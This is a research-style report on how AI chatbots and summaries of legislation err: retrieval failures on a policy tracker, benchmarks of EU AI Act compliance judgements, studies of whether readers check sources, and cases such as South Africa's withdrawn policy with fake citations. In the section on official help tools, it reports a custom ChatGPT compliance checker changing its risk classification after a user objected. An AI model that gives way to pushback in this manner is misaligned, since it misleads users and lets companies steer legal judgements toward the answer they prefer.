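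The 300 test questions came from articles on AI policy published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1. Relevance measures whether an answer addresses the question, and accuracy measures whether the answer is correct.

| System | Relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral alone | .733 | .581 |
| Original ColBERT, original Mistral | .746 | .605 |
| Retrained ColBERT, original Mistral | .744 | .580 |
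| Original ColBERT, retrained Mistral | .747 | .601 |
| Both retrained | .700 | .559 |
| GPT-5.4 alone, without web search | .744 | .777 |

Fetching documents raised Mistral's accuracy by only 2.4 points, and retraining both parts produced the worst system. With 300 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 6 points, so the differences between the Mistral systems could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4's 17-point lead is too large to be explained that way. However, GPT-5.4 scored no higher than Mistral on relevance, so a user who judged answers by whether they addressed the question would not have noticed that GPT-5.4 was more accurate.

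GPT-5.4 answered from what it had learned in training. Mathur and colleagues did not test it with AGORA's documents, so the experiment can't show whether retrieval would help a strong model.

### Why better search did not give better answers

Retraining ColBERT raised its average score over 50 test searches from .64 to as much as .75 on one common measure. The researchers gave each search a score of 1 if the first relevant segment was the top result, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on.

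But Mistral received all 20 segments, so the number of relevant ones among them mattered more. The original ColBERT's top 20 included 59% of the relevant segments, and the retrained versions' top 20 included 48% to 51%. Some of that drop may not be real, because the researchers looked for relevant segments only among the original ColBERT's top 50 results and gave the retrained versions no credit for finding others.

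Even the original program left out 41% of the relevant segments on average. If someone asks how states regulate hiring software, the answer may omit several states' laws because they didn't rank in the top 20.

Better search also can't find a document that isn't in the collection. Mathur and colleagues found that in some of these cases, stronger retrieval made the wrong answers more confident, probably because the passages resembled the question more closely and so looked like better evidence.

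The researchers also measured faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the fetched text supports. The score was .78 for the original Mistral and .80 for the retrained one, with Mistral itself as the judge. A higher score does not guarantee correct answers, because an answer that accurately repeats an outdated law would still get full marks.

### Wrong year, wrong country, wrong kind of organisation

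One test question was which section of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 allows the creation of AI research institutes. Congress passes a defence act every year, often with similar wording. The 2026 act was not in AGORA, so the system fetched earlier ones. The original Mistral sometimes presented the old provisions as part of the 2026 act. The retrained Mistral did not make that mistake, although it still discussed the earlier acts.

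Another question was about the public sector's role in speeding up AI adoption in South Korea. AGORA had no documents on that, and the system fetched passages from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia. Mistral described those countries' policies as South Korea's. In similar cases, its answers included a note that the right documents were missing and the names of the countries the passages came from, so the mistake was avoidable.

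Governments copy one another's terms, which makes their AI laws easy for search software to confuse. Place names can cause confusion too. A search for Virginia's AI policies returned a bill from West Virginia as its sixth result. ColBERT takes each word fragment in the question, finds the most similar fragment in the passage, and adds up those similarities:

score(question, passage) = Σ (highest similarity between each question fragment and any passage fragment)

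"Virginia" therefore matches well in a West Virginia bill, and the formula subtracts nothing for the extra "West".

The same method has trouble with exclusions. One question was about testbeds run by organisations "other than" major governmental bodies, and the first three results all came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The phrase "governmental bodies" probably led the method to retrieve government documents, which the user wanted to exclude. The method also did poorly on a question that combined a federal bill on grants with an Arizona bill. The top result was a Utah bill that wasn't mentioned in the question.

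Mathur and colleagues give these errors as examples and don't count how often each kind occurred. Missing documents may have been unusually common because the test questions came from articles about recent policies. But people often ask chatbots about recent policies.

### What an expert thought, and what depends on the small model

A policy researcher who knows Turkey and the EU reviewed three of the system's answers. The first opened with the claim that the EU AI Act and Turkey's national AI strategy both sort AI systems into tiers of risk. Halfway through, it said that the Turkish strategy doesn't explicitly mention such tiers. The opening claim was fabricated, and a reader who stopped there would not have seen the contradiction.

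The second answer compared Turkey's strategy with other countries' AI laws. The researcher liked it overall but thought it missed the main point, that the strategy doesn't mention any harms from AI. Retrieval is badly suited to finding such an omission, because no passage in the strategy lists what it leaves out. The third answer was the researcher's favourite, although it recommended following international standards without naming any. Other policy experts gave similar feedback at a workshop. Three answers are far too few to estimate an error rate.

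The low accuracy scores depend heavily on Mistral 7B, as GPT-5.4's result shows. The self-contradiction about Turkey probably does too, and a stronger model would be less likely to use a passage about Singapore to answer a question about South Korea. The search errors don't depend on Mistral, because ColBERT chose the passages. The 2026 defence act was missing from AGORA, and a different model wouldn't have changed that.

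### Judging whether an AI system complies

Some companies want a model to judge whether their product complies with the law, as well as explain the law to them. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, tests how well models can do this, using 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The researchers had a language model write the excerpts and build violations into about two-thirds of them. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the EU AI Act.

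Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten models, given the relevant article, then rated the excerpts on the same scale. Their agreement with the experts' median rating ranged from .62 for o3 mini to .86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Gemini was within one point of the experts on all but 7 excerpts.

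The experts did not always agree. Their ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of .65, and one excerpt on credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s. A model's agreement with the median rating can't be compared directly with that alpha, because taking the median removes much of the experts' inconsistency.

Some models were too lenient. o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on 2%. GPT-4o's ratings were almost half a point too high on average, although it ranked the excerpts in nearly the right order. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced this bias but made its ratings worse on every other measure. Five of the ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were slightly stricter than the experts on average. A lenient error is worse for the public than a strict one because it may let a company release a system that breaks the law.

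Marino and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot from September 2025, and all ten models are now old. The task was also easier than a tracker chatbot's in one important way, because it did not require finding the right law.

### Newer models and official help tools

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight assistants on 110 questions about the EU AI Act. GPT-5.5 met every criterion for a correct answer on 89% of the questions, both with web search and with a simple retrieval system that fetched just five excerpts. Of five specialised assistants, two scored 89% and 90%, and the other three scored between 63% and 81%. The top two specialised assistants ranked above GPT-5.5 overall, mainly because their answers were shorter and their references more precise.

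Many of the failures were omissions. The Act requires companies that use a high-risk system to take action if it may present a certain kind of risk, but in 30 of 48 gradings the assistants' answers did not say which kind. In 36 of 48 gradings, answers about using sensitive data to correct bias did not mention data protection law. *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026) likewise found that a system was strong on the Act's core duties but weaker where other laws applied.

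The 89% figure may overstate accuracy in some ways and understate it in others. An answer that meets every criterion counts as correct even if it also contains a fabrication. The two questions that assistants failed most often asked whether certain supporting tools are high-risk. The grading required a clear "no", and assistants lost the mark for "not necessarily". "Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, because the exemption for narrow tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people. The test also used the law as of 1 May 2026, but amendments with new deadlines took effect on 27 July, during testing, so an assistant could have lost marks for giving the new deadlines.

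Almost every answer sounded professional, including those from the worst assistants: 99% of the gradings for tone were passes.

Official help tools have had less testing. The European Commission offers a Compliance Checker and a service desk where human experts answer questions (*Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*). The checker, which the Commission describes as a beta version (*EU AI Act Compliance Checker*), is a questionnaire with fixed rules and no language model. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 11 others and found that it covered the duties of companies that provide AI systems but not the article on companies that use them. On average, 83% of the sentences in the checker's reports contained a hedge such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate, but a small business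 could finish the questionnaire without knowing what to do.

Another checker, a custom version of ChatGPT, gave different answers to the same prompt depending on the underlying model. It wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right that time, but a company that wants a lower classification has a reason to object even when the answer is correct. Newer models seem steadier. When Virgolin and colleagues asked each question after a long conversation and then challenged the answer, GPT-5.5's score stayed at 89% with retrieval but fell to 85% with web search.

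RTR's chatbot runs on Mistral Small 3, and RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* describes the chatbot's answers as initial assistance without legal consequences. RTR had GPT-4o compare these answers with prepared ones but gives no scores. The nearest evidence is in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well the related Mistral Small 3.2, with retrieval, sorted 339 invented AI systems by risk. F1 was .87 for prohibited systems and .85 for high-risk ones, but the model classified only 29% of the minimal-risk systems correctly and put most of the rest in the "limited risk" tier. A language model wrote the scenarios for each tier, so some of the reference labels may be wrong.

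The poor result for minimal risk makes sense. A system is minimal-risk when none of the Act's special duties apply to it, but software that always fetches the most similar articles will fetch some duties anyway.

### From a gap in the tracker to a confident answer

A person who browses AGORA for South Korean policies can see that it has none on the public sector. The chatbot fetched 20 passages anyway, and Mistral wrote an answer from them. RTR's instruction to use only the provided sources would not have prevented this, because the passages about Singapore and Australia were among those sources.

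Deliberate gaps in a tracker can mislead in the same way. AGORA leaves out most general laws, so a chatbot built on it could answer a question about AI in lending by citing a few narrow AI bills and never mention ordinary lending law. Even if every citation were accurate, a user who checked them all would not discover that the most important law was missing.

Tags can also affect a chatbot's answers, even if it never displays them. Mathur and colleagues' system searches each segment's text together with its date, issuing authority and any tags that annotators have added. If a question uses the same words as a tag, the search may favour laws that annotators have already tagged over newer ones that they haven't. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect.

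A tracker could prevent some of these errors by filtering by country and date before it searches for similar passages. That would have kept Singapore's policies out of the answer on South Korea, although the chatbot might still have presented an unrelated Korean law as relevant. To find out how often this happens, the tracker's staff could remove a law from the collection, ask about it, and count how often the chatbot responds that it doesn't have the text.

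## Whether readers check summaries against the text

A summary that omits an exemption does little harm to someone who goes on to read the bill. Little is known about how often people who work on policy do that. Surveys measure how many of them use AI, and experiments measure how members of the public check its output, but nobody appears to have studied both use and checking in the same people.

### What policy staff report

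The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) surveys staff in US state legislatures. Its latest figures appear in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter from the POPVOX Foundation, which helps legislatures adopt new tools. The consulting firm Penta Group surveys federal officials, and Hawkins (2026) reported its results for Axios in *AI use surges among policymakers*. Two other surveys went to institutions instead of individuals. COSAC (2026), a conference of the European affairs committees of the EU's parliaments, collected replies by February. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments, gave an early result from its survey in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026).

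| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL, 2025 | State legislative staff | Using AI tools in legislative work | 44%, up from 20% in 2024 |
| Penta Group, 2026 | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | AI informs their perspective on a topic | 27%, up from 17% in 2025 |
| COSAC, 2026 | 36 parliaments and chambers | Having AI tools for drafting or summarising documents | 18 of 36 |
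| COSAC, 2026 | The same 36 | Having AI tools for analysing legislative proposals | 5 of 36 |
| IPU, 2026 | Parliaments worldwide | Using AI | 88% (preliminary) |

None of these results is specifically about reading bills. The phrase "in legislative work", from Pluribus News (2025), would include transcribing a hearing. NCSL's slides on its 2023 survey list summaries as one of several uses, alongside transcription and informational mailers. The wording of a survey question matters a great deal. The headline of Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026) puts daily AI use among Washington policy insiders at 96%, while only 27% of Penta's respondents said AI informs their views. The two surveys had different respondents, but someone can easily use AI every day to fix emails and never ask it about a bill.

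Surveys of institutions can overstate or understate AI use. Few staff may use a summarising tool that their parliament has bought. According to the IPU, officials from 23 parliaments who met in Rome in May 2026 described much of the AI use in their institutions as informal and undeclared, which a questionnaire about official tools would miss. Only two of the chambers that answered COSAC, the French Senate and Malta's parliament, reported using AI to track EU legislation. The IPU's full survey, published in November, covers 118 chambers in 89 countries. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, quotes the survey's conclusion that accountability for AI in parliaments "remains largely unaddressed".

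KMUW (2026) reports that some Kansas lawmakers told the Kansas News Service they had used chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote. In Congress, each member's office decides how much AI its staff may use, according to an interview in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI*, so no single office is typical. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* found wide adoption of AI and no effect on policy outcomes, but it studied what members write, which can't show whether they read a bill or only its summary.

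The most reassuring account is in *How State Government Affairs Teams Are Actually Using AI*, by Quorum, which sells a tracker. Two users on a panel said they check a summary's key claims, such as budget figures, against the full text before acting on it. One said, "I always read the relevant sections myself." These users may not be typical, because a vendor is unlikely to invite careless customers onto a panel. Checking a summary's claims is also unlikely to reveal what it leaves out, such as SB 53's computing threshold.

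### How often people open the source

Most people searching the web don't open the sources behind an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025, which included 68,879 Google searches. Of these, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one.

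The 1% figure is more useful here than the gap between 8% and 15%, which may not be an effect of the summaries, since Google chose which searches got one. Searches phrased as questions got summaries far more often than searches of one or two words, and a person with a simple question may need only a sentence. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which had summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March. Above all, these were members of the public looking things up for their own purposes, and a committee aide whose name goes on a memo has more reason to check.

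People check sources more often in studies that give them a task, but they still usually don't. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants clicked about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of any chatbot tested. Their satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. *Show me the evidence* (Warren et al., 2026) cites an earlier question-answering experiment in which people opened at least one source 22% to 28% of the time.

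Warren and colleagues got a very different result when they made checking easier. Participants had to accept or decline an AI system's verdict on a claim, and two passages of evidence were one click away on the same page. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any.

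Convenience probably explains part of the difference, but the task matters too. Participants in the fact-checking study only had to decide whether the AI was right. Legislative staff sometimes have that task, for example when they prepare testimony on one bill. When they skim two hundred summaries to see what is new, they are more like the people in Pew's records.

### Whether checking catches the error

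Readers who open the source can still miss a mistake. In a small observational study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answering questions with ChatGPT's help checked sources 30 times, and in 4 of those cases they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot. They tended to start from its answer and stop at the first source that agreed, and some checked the answer by asking the same chatbot.

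*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help for people checking AI output. The 162 participants, American adults recruited online, judged short AI-written answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last could open an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was correct.

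The published averages also imply how many wrong answers each group accepted. Accepted answers include some right and some wrong ones, while accurate judgments consist of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Subtracting one total from the other removes the right answers, and with 30% of answers wrong the result is:

share of wrong answers accepted = (share of all answers accepted − accuracy + .30) / .60

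| Help available | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but people who saw the AI explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They did well overall only because they also accepted nearly all the right ones. The explanations may have been unusually persuasive, since the researchers prompted the model to justify each answer. Even so, a tracker that adds an AI explanation to an AI summary could make its readers less careful.

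Linking each sentence of a summary to the matching section of the bill looks more worthwhile, but it may not reveal an exemption that the summary leaves out. The software in this study picked paragraphs that resembled the answer, and a paragraph containing an exemption may not resemble a summary that omits it. For answers that drew on several parts of the article, people with the full text did best, although their lead over the group with three paragraphs could have been chance. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people with retrieved passages worked faster but missed more key information.

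This experiment can't show how often people would check in ordinary work, because the researchers discarded responses to articles for which a participant had not opened the help, and replaced participants who repeatedly left it unopened. Legislative staff would know better than these participants where a bill's exemptions usually are, but a bill is also much harder to read than a news article. Expertise also doesn't guarantee that readers will catch errors. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which specialists trusted wrong AI output too much when it came with a helpful-looking diagram.

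### Labels and warnings

Nobody appears to have tested whether a label such as AGORA's flag for unreviewed machine output leads people to open the text of the law. Most related research measures other things. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), for example, is about how readers see a writer after learning that the writer used AI. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. If the same is true of trackers, a label may have the least effect on the staff who use AI most.

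Warnings about accuracy have a mixed record. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of three interventions meant to stop people relying too much on AI. Each worked in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people tell when to trust the AI, and some participants became more confident after a bad decision. A warning that makes readers doubt every summary equally has little value for a tracker, because readers will either ignore it or stop using the good summaries too.

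Some designs interrupt users by delaying the system's answer or asking for their own judgment first. This would be too disruptive for someone sorting hundreds of bills, but a tracker could do it only when users export a summary, which is when it matters most, by asking whether they have opened the text.

According to *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026), Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires each of its institutional documents to carry a colour-coded declaration of how much AI contributed. It also bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source. Staff who need a citable document therefore have a reason to involve a person, even if they don't care about the label. The rule doesn't stop readers from believing an automated summary without checking it.

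### What summaries do to readers who don't check

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on the topic's benefits, four on its harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, drawn only from those results, that emphasised either the benefits or the harms.

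The summaries moved people's attitudes towards whichever side they emphasised by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Summaries of harms also shifted support for related policies by about 0.3 points, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on policy support. These changes are modest, but the summaries added no information to the page. They influenced people by what they left out, as a summary of a bill might if it listed the duties and none of the exemptions. The sample summary was headed "AI Overview", so an AI label did not prevent the effect, though the experiment had no unlabelled version for comparison.

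Participants could not click on the results, and most finished the study in under five minutes. Policy staff would normally have more time and more knowledge of the subject. That knowledge may partly protect them, because summaries of benefits had more influence on people less familiar with the topic. If so, a specialist in technology law would be less easily influenced than a legislator's only policy aide, who may have to cover AI along with farming and roads.

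People also seem to misjudge how much they rely on summaries. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI summaries of product reviews on 278 people, who often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Product reviews are very different from legislation, but the result is a reason to be skeptical when staff say they treat summaries only as a starting point.

### Replacing reading, or replacing not reading

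People often wouldn't read a bill if they had no summary, although the case against summaries assumes they would. According to Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025), state legislators introduced 130,120 bills in the first half of 2025, or about 2,600 per state. At fifteen minutes each, one state's bills would take a full-time reader sixteen weeks. Staff without summaries therefore choose what to read by title, by keyword or because a lobbyist called. SB 53's official title gives almost no indication of its contents, so even a summary that omitted the computing threshold would help an aide decide whether to open the bill.

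That defence works for sorting bills, but not for the few that an aide would have read anyway. If the aide reads only the summaries of those bills, they save time but miss the exemptions. Summaries can help with sorting and replace close reading in the same office. The Quorum panel's users said they could review more bills than before. This is an improvement if they still read the important bills as closely as they used to, but less of one if "review" now means reading a paragraph.

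Nobody appears to have observed policymakers using a tracker, either in an experiment or through its usage logs. Tracker companies probably already have data they could start with. POLITICO Pro's staff, for example, could compare how often users open the text of bills just below and just above its 500-word minimum for summaries. They would need to look separately at bills that users later acted on, such as by writing a memo or contacting a sponsor. Fewer openings among those bills would be evidence that summaries were replacing reading, whereas fewer openings overall might only mean that people had stopped opening irrelevant bills. The logs would miss anyone who read the bill on the legislature's own website, and the comparison would cover only very short bills, which are the easiest to read in full.

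A trial with real legislative staff would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give all participants the same twenty bills and an afternoon to write a memo on the ones that matter to hospitals. Some would get only the titles, some accurate summaries, and some summaries that omit an important exemption, and all would have links to the full text. If the group with faulty summaries missed the exemption more often than the group with only titles, the faulty summaries would be doing harm. If the group with only titles never opened that bill, even a faulty summary might be better than none.

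## Cases in which unchecked text or tracker figures reached policymakers

Since 2025, journalists and researchers have described several cases in which machine-written text or a tracker's bill count reached policymakers. None of these accounts describes an unreviewed tracker summary changing a decision on AI law. In the closest case, a chatbot's summary of an amendment appeared on a congressional committee's website.

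### A chatbot's summary in the public record

The House Rules Committee decides which amendments the US House of Representatives will debate. Its page for the annual defence bill, *H.R. 8800* (House Rules Committee, 2026), lists amendments with a short summary and a status such as "submitted" or "withdrawn", much as a tracker would. On a similar list for an earlier defence bill, the committee noted that the summaries were "derived from information provided by sponsors". Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defence act (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*), so staff have good reason to sort them by summary.

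In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, submitted an amendment summary containing a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A Post reporter shared a screenshot, and the line later disappeared from the summary, The Advocate reported. Luna replied that staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar, not to write the amendment, according to The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*.

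Luna also said, correctly, that there was "nothing illegal" about using AI for a summary. House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation, but a summary isn't legislation. The Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, and nobody it asked knew of anyone formally disciplined for breaking either chamber's AI rules.

The reporter noticed the summary because of the stray time stamp. If the staffer had deleted that line, the summary would have looked like hundreds of others in the table. The text before the stamp described the amendment as "Identical to H.R. 100" from an earlier Congress, a claim that a busy aide could easily have relied on. Neither the Post nor The New Republic reported whether the claim was correct or whether anyone had used the summary to make a decision.

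### Bills drafted with chatbots

On 17 August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' proposals into bill text. Politico's reporter interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. One person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend more time fixing such drafts than they would need to write them from scratch.

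The mistakes are small but can change what a law does. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another source described a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. AI drafts also cite the wrong statutes. The first two mistakes resemble the distortions that models make in summaries, but they are in the bill itself, so an accurate summary would repeat them.

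Politico's figure for the growth in workload is weaker evidence than its interviews. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, from 3,271 to 5,623. The figure comes from 2025 testimony by Burke, who heads the office, and covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. Burke's March 2026 testimony covers 13 months, in which requests rose 5.7%, from 21,979 in the previous Congress to 23,239 in this one. Without the first 60 days, requests fell about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616, so members' offices may simply have sent their requests earlier.

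But the lawyers complain about how long each request takes, which a count of requests doesn't measure. Burke wrote in March that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to revise. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) places the strain within a much longer decline in Congress's ability to make policy. The office's attorneys are also less experienced, averaging 12.1 years in Burke's 2025 figures, down from 15.5 in 2018.

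In the cases described to Politico, the lawyers caught the errors before the bills went any further. But since 2025, members' offices have been able to choose a "formatting only" service, in which the lawyers' office formats a draft without legal review. Burke introduced the service to reduce the backlog, and he did not connect it with AI in his testimony. An AI-written draft that goes through this service could be introduced without any of the office's lawyers checking its definitions or citations.

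Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-written. This does not rule out bills that were partly AI-written. People also do not always admit to using AI, and one staffer told Politico that it still feels taboo.

None of this reporting mentions a tracker, but some of it is indirectly relevant. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* repeats Politico's finding that staff who draft with AI learn the issue less deeply. Such staff would be less likely to notice when a tracker misdescribes their own bill.

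### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's case is the clearest of these because the government confirmed the error and acted on it. *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (Nozulela, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March and 1 April 2026. The communications department published the draft for public comment on 10 April. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that at least 10% of the draft's academic references were fictitious.

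Journalists at the news site News24 found the fake references, as ITWeb reported. News24 published its story on 25 April, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day after an internal review confirmed the problem. "The most plausible explanation is that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification," he said, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Malatsi was inferring how the references got there, but nobody disputes that they were fake. He also said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", in a statement carried by allAfrica's *South Africa*.

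The draft had passed through a government department and the cabinet before journalists caught the mistake, even though a fake reference is among the easiest errors to check. A reader only has to look up whether the journal published the article. If the draft had cited real articles but misdescribed their findings, the errors would have taken far longer to expose, because someone would have had to read the articles.

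The reports do not mention a tracker summary, but the case would have tested trackers' status fields. Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, and the formal notice appeared in the Government Gazette dated 12 June. A tracker that relied only on the Gazette would have listed the draft as an active proposal for nearly seven weeks after his announcement.

### A thousand state AI bills

The best-documented example of a tracker's output reaching policymakers is a count of AI bills, and no language model appears to have introduced an error into it. In May 2025, members of Congress were considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) argued for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. It opened by saying that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, almost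 eight a day, and warned of a "growing patchwork".

The 1,000-bill figure spread quickly. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that the "thousand-bill milestone reflects not coordination but chaos". Poynter (2025), which trains journalists and checks facts, reported in June that state lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 AI bills. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* was more careful, saying that "the vast majority" of the 1,000 were state bills. Some were therefore federal, a qualification easily lost when people repeat a round number. State bills alone may have exceeded 1,000 by the time Poynter published its report.

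The number most likely came from trackers with broad rules about what counts as an AI bill. MultiState's total for 2025 eventually reached 1,200, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) mentions a similarly inclusive database from Vanderbilt University's AI law lab. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) also gives more than 1,000 for 2025, and takes its 2026 figure from the National Conference of State Legislatures' tracker. Totals are much lower under stricter rules, with CAID, a data centre at the University of Denver, counting 657 "core" AI bills in 2025.

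Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills during the moratorium debate and estimated in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025) that about 40% of them weren't really about AI. Of the rest, about 90% did not seem to impose specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. About 80% of state bills never become law. At these rates, 1,000 bills would include about 600 that concern AI, of which 60 would impose specific requirements on developers, and 12 of those would become law.

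The last step is rough, since bills that regulate developers may fail more or less often than others. Adler concluded that perhaps 40 bills a year matter for the most advanced AI, and that most of those will fail. Others reached similar results. The Consumer Federation quotes Dean Ball, then a White House technology official, as saying that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. The Institute for Family Studies examined 276 enacted state laws and found that 33 of them, or 12%, had rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI.

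The larger number has a reasonable defence. A company's lawyers can't know in May which bills will pass, so they have to follow all the plausible ones, and the total is a fair measure of that burden. It also measures legislators' interest, which is how the Free State Foundation uses it. The case for preemption doesn't depend on there being 1,000 bills, since two strict laws in large states could conflict, and the Institute for Family Studies accepts that its findings don't rule out a federal standard. But the claim that AI developers already face chaos should be judged by the number of laws that bind them, and Adler is right to ask critics to name the contradictions.

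MultiState's count of 1,200 bills has also been misreported as a count of laws. The Institute for Family Studies, in rebutting the White House adviser David Sacks, refers to a "patchwork" of "1,200" laws. Whoever first replaced "bills" with "laws" made the same error as a summary that presents a proposed duty as one already in force.

The figure's influence is hard to judge. Congress left the moratorium out of the final budget bill, so the argument failed there. IAPP reports that at the end of 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Supporters of preemption had many other reasons, including lobbying by AI companies and a general dislike of regulation, and would probably have wanted the order even if the count had been 600.

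The number has since entered machine-written text. The "llmSummary" field in Longterm Wiki's *US State AI Legislation* gives growth from about 40 bills in 2019 to "1,080+ in 2025". Someone who reads only that field sees a precise-looking figure, but not who counted the bills or what qualified as one. Tagging errors can distort counts of what laws cover, but an accurate count of a very broad category can mislead just as badly.

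### Regulatory review in Virginia

McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that in July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use AI software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. The software scans regulations and guidance documents for text that agencies could streamline, and Youngkin aimed to cut regulation by a third. In a comment beneath the article, Vulcan's chief executive called it very inaccurate, denied working with two other clients it named and said nobody had contacted the company for comment. He did not specifically dispute the account of Virginia.

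McQue reports neither errors nor results from Virginia, so the case shows that a state government routinely uses machine analysis of law, but not whether the analysis is good. If the software wrongly marked a rule as redundant, the mistake would probably be easier to catch than one in a tracker, because an agency would normally have to look at the rule before repealing it. But if the software's description left out the one group that the rule protects, officials who relied on it could still approve the repeal.

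McQue's article gives a more direct example of an AI-generated description of law influencing a legislator. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, used language models to compare how other states protect the data they hold. She found a California law this way, contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then introduced a bill based on that law. She also uses models to summarize long bills in a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants.

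Nobody has reported a mistake in any of this, and Priestley says she has another person look over her work. Her bill concerns government data, not AI, and she used general language models rather than a tracker. Still, she relied partly on an AI-generated account of other states' laws to choose which one to base her bill on. If that account had left out a better law in Oregon, she would have had no reason to look for it. McQue also describes PolicyNote, a tracker from the company FiscalNote that also helps draft legislation. FiscalNote says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government but has not named them.

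### Why a harmful summary would be hard to trace

The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that tracker summaries do no harm. Reporters could spot the time stamp in Luna's summary and the fake articles in South Africa's policy without knowing any law. Specialists found the errors in draft bills because the House pays them to check the text line by line. Nothing in a tracker's summary would show that an exemption had been left out.

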